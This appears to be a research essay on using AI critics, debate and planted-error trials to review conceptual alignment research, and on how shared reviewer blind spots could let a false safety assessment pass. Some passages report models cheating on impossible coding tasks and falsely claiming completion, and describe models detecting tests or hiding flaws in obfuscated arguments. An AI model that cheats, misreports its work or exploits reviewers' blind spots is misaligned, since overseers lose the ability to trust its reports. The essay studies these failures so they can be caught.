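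Kim and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much expert time it takes to get one new, useful objection from an AI critic. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 48% of those to be correct, significant and well supported. At those rates, a list of 12 flags would contain about 1.5 new and useful objections. Checking the whole list takes 48 minutes, or about 32 minutes of expert time per new and useful objection. That is worthwhile if the aim is a better review of an important paper, but it adds to the time the expert spends.

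Adding more AI reviewers brings diminishing returns. One raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together raised 46%. If each raises five flags, using three instead of one adds 19 percentage points but triples the checking time, to as much as an hour. Some of that checking would be quick, because the AI reviewers repeated one another far more often than human reviewers did.

### Critics of conceptual work

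Flags on conceptual work take longer to check because the expert has to judge another argument. At ten minutes each, the middle of the range for LMCA's short critiques, checking 12 flags would take two hours, as long as many experts would spend on a short paper without help. An expert who only has to decide whether a flag is right, without scoring it on seven scales, should be faster, but perhaps not by much.

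The most direct evidence on AI assistance with conceptual judgments is discouraging. Cooper could see AI ratings when she rechecked her own for LMCA, but Cooper and colleagues report that the AI ratings seemed to add little to the benefit of rechecking alone.

This was one person's impression, and the models rated existing critiques rather than raising new objections to the position. Their ratings were also too inaccurate at the time to help her much. In the same test GPT-5, the best model, had an average loss of 0.169 against the group's final ratings, worse than the first attempts of all six human raters. The newest models are much better at rating critiques, so the result could be different now. But it does show that a trial of an AI critic needs to compare it with a second reading, not only a single one.

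Most AI-written critiques in LMCA are weak, but this doesn't reliably show how often models write good ones, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately chose many critiques on which AI judges disagreed. They also included some that the best AI judges had wrongly rated highly. A lab that used an AI judge to pick out a critic's best objections could likewise end up with some that the judge had overrated.

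Evidence from research drafts is more positive, at least for theory that includes mathematics. In 2026, ICML offered its authors a tool built by Google, which gave feedback on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 survey responses. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35% said the tool had identified significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. One author mentioned inconsistent formal definitions and missing theoretical justifications, which are similar to the faults reviewers look for in conceptual work.

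The people who built and hosted the tool wrote this account, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Still, an hour spent on repairs is better evidence of a real fault than a general statement that the feedback was helpful. It doesn't show how much reviewing time the repairs saved, because a reviewer might have found the same gap in five minutes or missed it altogether.

For purely conceptual papers, an organiser can ask AI critics for objections that an expert can check quickly. The Alignment Journal thinks models are good at finding faults that an editor can confirm from a quoted paragraph or two, including errors of fact and mathematics, unreliable inferences and neglect of standard counterarguments. One example is the definition of deception that was meant to avoid claims about a model's mind but referred to the sender's belief. If the critic quoted both passages, an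 expert could check the objection in a minute or two. It might take an hour to check an objection that the definition leaves out the kind of deception people care about, though that objection could be more important.

An organiser could ask the AI critic for at most five objections, and ask it to quote the passage each one attacks and explain what the paper would lose if the objection were right. The expert can then discard minor points without working out whether they are true. Kim and colleagues required a similar format, with a main claim followed by quotations as evidence, but their models still inflated minor issues. The expert therefore has to judge the importance of each objection independently.

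### When to use the critic

If authors use a critic before they submit, checking twelve flags takes 48 minutes of their time instead of a reviewer's, and the reviewer gets a paper with fewer simple faults. This is the easiest way to save expert hours, especially when the author is an AI system that is cheap to run. Its main weakness is that authors may ignore an objection that would require them to abandon the paper.

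An AI critic can help an editor decide whether to send a paper to reviewers at all. The Alignment Journal plans to give editors a list of faults that they can verify. Suppose checking the list takes 20 minutes and two reviewers would otherwise spend six hours each on the paper. The check saves time overall if it stops more than one paper in 36, assuming the editor stops only papers that deserve it. This could be the best use of a critic for a journal that receives many weak papers.

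A reviewer can also see the flags before reading the paper. This is most likely to shorten the review, because the reviewer can go straight to the suspected faults. But the flags may also anchor the reviewer, who then gives less thought to the rest of the paper. In Kim and colleagues' study, three AI reviewers commented on the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers 83% of the time, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. A reviewer who starts from the AI flags could therefore look at the right part of the paper and still miss the objection that human reviewers would raise.

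For this reason the Alignment Journal expects to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own. It accepts that this may waste some time if the report raises issues the reviewer would have wanted to address. This order protects the reviewer's independence, but it prevents the critic from shortening the first reading. The critic can only add to the review or save time in the later discussion.

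One way to save hours while keeping that order is to use fewer reviewers. Three reviewers at six hours each take 18 hours, while two who each spend another 48 minutes on flags take 13.6. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms and another human covered 26%, so a panel with one AI member may lose little variety. But they consider AI reviewers a complement to people, not a substitute. The case for replacing a reviewer is weaker still for conceptual papers, because the missing third reviewer might have been the only one to question the paper's main definition.

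The price of the AI report hardly affects these choices. The ICLR feedback cost about 50 cents per review and the AAAI reviews under $1 per paper. Klotzbücher and colleagues put OpenAIReview, an open-source tool, at roughly $4 per paper, and the Alignment Journal expects to pay about $30 for a report from a specialised service. At $100 an hour, an expert's 48 minutes of checking twelve flags costs $80, while checking five costs $33. A $30 report with five good flags therefore costs $63 in total, less than a free report with twelve.

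### A trial that would settle the question

NeurIPS has designed a randomized experiment for its 2026 reviews that comes close to what is needed. It assigns participating reviewers to work alone, use a model freely, or use it with structured guidance. Senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The experiment should show whether a model improves reviews of machine-learning papers. A trial for conceptual work would also need planted errors, because without them nobody could tell whether assisted reviewers had found more of the errors in a paper.

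An organiser could take papers that several experts consider sound and plant two errors in most of them. Suitable errors include a term that changes meaning between two sections, a conclusion slightly stronger than the argument supports, and a missing reply to a standard objection. Two experts who take no further part in the study should agree that each change is a serious fault. The remaining fifth of the papers should stay unaltered, to show how often reviewers accept a false objection.

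Reviewers would then work under three conditions, in random order and on different papers:

1. They read the paper and give a verdict.
2. They do the same, then reread the paper and revise their verdict.
3. They read the paper and give a verdict, then see five AI flags and revise it.

Cooper's experience with LMCA is the reason for the second condition. Without it, the organiser might credit the critic with an improvement that came from looking at the paper twice. To test whether a critic can shorten the first reading, the organiser would add a fourth condition in which reviewers see the critic's flags from the start.

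The trial should record three results:

- **Time.** Software should log working minutes until the final verdict, including the time spent on flags. The organiser should decide beforehand to compare average minutes. When Lijo reanalysed a study of programmers using AI, the same 246 tasks gave a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one summarised them.
- **Planted errors found.** Someone who doesn't know the condition should count the planted errors in each final report, along with any false objections.
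- **Changed verdicts.** Reviewers should give a score before and after they reread or see the flags. A lower score is an improvement if the paper contains planted errors, and a mistake if the copy is clean.

If reviewers find 40% of the planted errors with one method and 60% with another, the trial needs about 95 errors per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each condition would then need 48 reviews of altered papers and 12 of clean ones. With three conditions and two hours per review, the total is 360 hours, or $36,000 at $100 an hour. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about four times as many errors. These figures are minimums, because reviews by the same person or of the same paper are not independent.

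Suppose rereading takes 135 minutes in total and reveals 50% of the errors, while using the critic takes 150 minutes and reveals 60%. With two errors per paper, using the critic takes 15 more minutes and reveals 0.2 more errors, which is 75 minutes per extra error. Real papers may contain fewer serious errors. If only one paper in five has one, each extra error takes 750 more minutes (12.5 hours) to find. That could still be reasonable for a safety case, but not for a 250-word proposal.

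## Errors that reviewers share

Planted errors can show how many flaws a single reviewer misses. A lab that relies on several reviewers also needs to know how often they all miss the same flaw.

Suppose ten reviewers read an argument with a fatal flaw, and each has a 40% chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, all ten will miss it with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. But suppose they all learned the subject from the same few people, and as a result they all miss the same 30% of fatal flaws. If each reviewer also misses one in seven of the other flaws, each still has a 40% miss rate overall, but all ten will miss the flaw about 30% of the time.

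In general, if the whole group is blind to a share *s* of flaws, and each reviewer independently misses a share *m* of the rest, the chance that all *k* reviewers miss a flaw is

s + (1 − s)mᵏ.

| Reviewers | Independent misses | Group blind to 10% of flaws | Group blind to 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
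| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 30% |

A lab that tests one reviewer at a time will get 40% in every case, so it can't tell which column describes its group. In the last column, the second reviewer provides almost all the benefit of adding people.

People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than if their failures had been independent.

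Shared errors also limit what a lab gains by averaging scores. In the earlier middle case, a single review has a reliability of 0.25. If a fifth of the noise is common to every reviewer, the average score cannot correlate with quality above 0.79, however many reviews the lab averages. The shared error also raises the correlation between two reviewers' scores from 0.25 to 0.40, which makes the group look more reliable.

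### How a false safety assessment could pass review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors of this kind could lead a lab to deploy a dangerous model even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. In the plan they criticise, each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The lab combines the research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

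The argument is about tasks that have no clear criterion of success and that people judge badly. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no precise criterion either, but people do it reliably. They may be consistently wrong, however, about how far the results of an honesty test on a weak model apply to a much stronger one. If a lab trains agents on human verdicts about such questions, the agents will learn the mistakes in those verdicts, and reviewers with the same views will later approve the agents' work.

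Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 90% of the errors they catch and none of the others. The drafts now contain 28 errors, and reviewers catch eight of them. The work has improved, and reviewers miss 20 errors, the same number as before. But a lab that still believes its reviewers catch 80% of errors will infer from the eight caught that they missed only two. If training also teaches the agent to replace obvious gaps with persuasive but wrong justifications, the number of hidden errors grows.

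Reviewers may not think to look for some of the agents' errors. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. A person designing the test would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer who concentrates on the method might not read the file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test from details that a reviewer would never check. Later, agents may rely on concepts that people cannot understand.

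Even if every paper is sound, the lab can combine their evidence wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. For illustration, suppose the lab starts with a 20% probability of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the lab treats the papers as independent, the probability falls to about 0.02%. If it instead allows a 10% chance that the theory is false, which would make all ten results uninformative, the probability is about 2%, some 80 times higher.

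Agents that share weights and training data are likely to produce many such connections, and a lab may not know about all of them. Asking an agent to choose a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but the lab would have to trust the agent's choice.

Other sciences often recover from mistakes like these because later experiments expose them. In alignment, a mistake might not be exposed until someone deploys a misaligned model.

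The weakest part of the case is the evidence that such errors already get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from spring 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work when they cannot do what they are asked. But the developers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could detect the misleading work. It is much harder to measure how often similar failures go unnoticed in real research.

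A lab could also discount AI-written research heavily because it knows some of it is wrong. A million papers might then shift its opinion no more than a few thousand careful human papers would. That would waste most of the research, but it wouldn't produce false confidence. The risk of false confidence is greatest if the lab discounts each paper only slightly and then counts them all as independent evidence.

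### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than experimental work and has a poorer record. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future still disagree about questions that are generations old, whereas physicists and biologists have settled many of theirs. But labs can automate experimental alignment research before they solve this problem, then use an enormous amount of that research to find out how to evaluate conceptual work.

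There are good reasons to expect the first stage to work. Researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and inspect its internals, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Companies also have strong commercial incentives to automate similar research in other sciences. And building an AI system that can do conceptual research might not take much conceptual research, just as building an AI physicist would not take much new physics.

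In the second stage, automated researchers would test supervision methods on questions with known answers. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Philosophy also offers some test material, because philosophers agree more often on whether an objection is strong than on the larger question it concerns.

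The automated researchers would also study where arguments come from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. A lab with strong evidence that a model is honestly trying to help can therefore rely on its arguments more than it could if reviewers had only read them. To get that evidence, the lab could train a model on problems of one difficulty, test its behaviour on harder ones, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems that nobody can check.

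Bowkis and colleagues doubt that last step. A model trained to predict the results of honesty tests will learn only what the tests measure about honesty. To know whether its skill carries over to designing better tests, someone must be able to judge the new tests or have a theory good enough to predict the answer.

This objection doesn't defeat the plan, because Carlsmith aims only for research at the level of top human experts, which people can already judge to some extent. The plan would also replace many untested judgments with tested ones. But the inference from problems people can check to problems they can't is itself a conceptual argument, and every reviewer might accept it for the same bad reason. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for even the first such AI researcher would be partly conceptual.

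### Whether checking is easier than producing

Any plan to supervise AI research is more practical if checking research takes less effort than producing it. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that it does in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Football fans can see who is winning even if they can't play, and customers can compare phones they couldn't make.

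Leike thinks academic research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. A NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet by Leike's figures, two committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions about which papers deserve a talk or special mention.

Those rates are less impressive than they look. Committees that accepted papers at random would have agreed on about 65% of decisions. The 94% appears to count as agreement all the papers that neither committee singled out. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees singled out almost entirely different papers but still agreed on 95% of all the papers, compared with about 94% if they had chosen at random.

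Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. But he makes two large exceptions. Work designed to deceive people may be much harder for them to evaluate, and it is unclear how much easier evaluating work is than producing it when nobody can run a test. If reviewers aren't allowed to run a program, rewriting it could take less effort than finding a hidden flaw. Conceptual work falls under the second exception, and AI-written conceptual work may fall under both.

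John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). His example was that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program, and can send back one that might not stop and ask for one that clearly will. An editor can likewise return an obscure paper and ask for a clearer one.

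Wentworth answered that this fails against an author who is searching for work that will fool the customer. He thought reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if they faced a death sentence for missing one. Christiano replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a fault.

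Christiano's other reply is more useful to someone running a review. A security hole in a program may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it, and an AI critic can do the finding. Leike makes the same point about bugs in a large codebase in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One commenter objected that confirming one problem after another never shows that there are none left.

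Christiano asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise after someone has explained them, and said he knew of none in software. Wentworth thought this proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. LMCA offers some evidence from conceptual work. After hours of discussion, its raters still disagreed widely about three of 52 critiques. This suggests that reviewers can usually agree about an objection once somebody has raised it, but that conceptual work does contain the kind of exception Christiano asked for.

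In 2024 Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, with examples from his house. He expects that if he researched almost any object he owns, he would find flaws he had never noticed. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes his neck sore hours later, and he may not connect the two. He expects people who delegate alignment research to get work with similar flaws, because they don't know what to look for.

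Commenters replied that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. For example, finding out whether a chair is comfortable takes less effort than building one. Wentworth accepted that customers can get the qualities they know how to check. But if people's survival depends on a system having a quality that nobody can check for, getting the other qualities won't be enough.

For a lab choosing research proposals, Christiano and Leike have the better argument, since every flaw the lab can easily confirm improves its choice. A lab deciding whether to rely on a safety case has more reason to worry about Wentworth's argument. That lab needs to know that no fatal flaw remains, and it doesn't help that the case took even longer to write.

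### Debate between models

One proposed way to find the remaining flaws is to give a second AI system an incentive to look for them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and training them by rewarding whichever one convinces the judge.

Debate might help a judge who knows less than either model. Suppose one model presents an argument with 1,000 steps. The judge can't check them all, but the opponent can point to the half that contains a mistake, then to half of that, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has to check only one step. A model defending a false conclusion has to defend a false step somewhere, and an equally capable opponent gains by finding it.

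The opponent can also supply an example that the judge would not have thought of. A reviewer might accept a definition of deception until an opponent brings up the loan-assessment model with its harsher summaries. Deciding whether that example refutes the definition is much easier than inventing it.

But the opponent needs to know where the mistake is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a model breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the bad one. The opponent can say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, because if each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. But the opponent could say the same about a correct argument of that length, so a judge who relies on this objection will either reject some true conclusions or accept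 some false ones. If only one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random would find it only 5% of the time.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover–estimator debate. One model breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability. They proved that an honest model can win without doing much more computation than its opponent, as long as small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. Long conceptual arguments may not meet that condition.

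Debate has had encouraging results in experiments with easier questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story debated the answer, and 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

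In both experiments, the debaters had information that the judges lacked and could quote the story to prove a point. An expert reviewing a definition of agency usually has the whole text already but is unsure how to weigh it. A test closer to expert review would have experts judge debates about conceptual arguments with known flaws. For such tests, Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that specialists can answer reliably and other people can't, so that the specialists' answers can serve as the answer key.

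They also see two reasons why debate may not be enough for a safety assessment. First, no matter how finely the models divide the question, some parts will still be judgments on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model. Second, debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion is true if every step is. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and existing debate methods have no good way to do that.

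Two copies of one model may also miss the same flaws. If neither debater notices a flaw, the judge won't hear about it, and a debate in which the critic finds nothing will look like good evidence that the argument is sound.

### Tests that expose shared errors

An organiser can look for shared blind spots by planting flaws, as Carlsmith suggests doing with subtly bad philosophical arguments. Several people must read the same flawed text. Suppose five reviewers read the same 30 short arguments, each with one planted flaw, mixed in with some sound ones. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of the flaws, there is a 4% chance that all five will miss the same two or more. If each still misses 40% overall, but 10% of flaws are of a kind that all five miss, the chance is 83%. At ten minutes per argument, the five reviewers would spend 25 hours in total on the flawed ones.

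The organiser should then explain the missed flaws to the reviewers. If the reviewers recognise the flaws at once, they may only have needed more time or a better checklist. If they still see nothing wrong, the group may need people with different training.

Planted flaws test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. Some of those errors may be unlike any that a person would plant.

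Reviewers from outside the field can find flaws that nobody planted. Suppose the usual reviewers find 20 genuine flaws in a set of papers, and a group of philosophers or security engineers finds ten, including five that the usual reviewers also found. The outsiders found a quarter of the flaws on the usual reviewers' list. If their ten are also a quarter of all the flaws, there are 40 in total, and the two groups together have missed 15. The real total is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find and the two groups may share some blind spots.

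Outsiders will also raise objections that specialists answered long ago. Specialists shouldn't alone decide which objections are new and valid, because they may dismiss one for the same reason they missed it. An organiser could ask them to write down where the answer to an objection appears, then let the outsider read it and respond.

Old mistakes make good test material because they fooled experts. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. In alignment, an organiser could use the original version of MIRI's paper on delayed predictions, whose main proof had gaps that only one of three reviewers found. It is hard to find reviewers who don't already know about the errors. AI models were probably trained on the refutation of any famous argument, so obscure or unpublished arguments are better for testing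 them.

Researchers can also restate a claim so that an experiment or a proof can settle part of it. If ten papers depend on the same theory of how models behave, researchers could test the theory's predictions in a new setting before anyone relies on the papers. For a mathematical argument, they could use a proof checker to verify that the conclusion follows from the definitions, which leaves reviewers more time to consider whether the definitions are the right ones.

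Adding a partial test to a review can catch more of the remaining fatal flaws than adding reviewers. If all the reviewers in a group miss the same 30% of fatal flaws, going from two reviewers to ten reduces the share that gets through by only about one percentage point. An experiment that exposes a third of those shared misses would reduce it by ten points.
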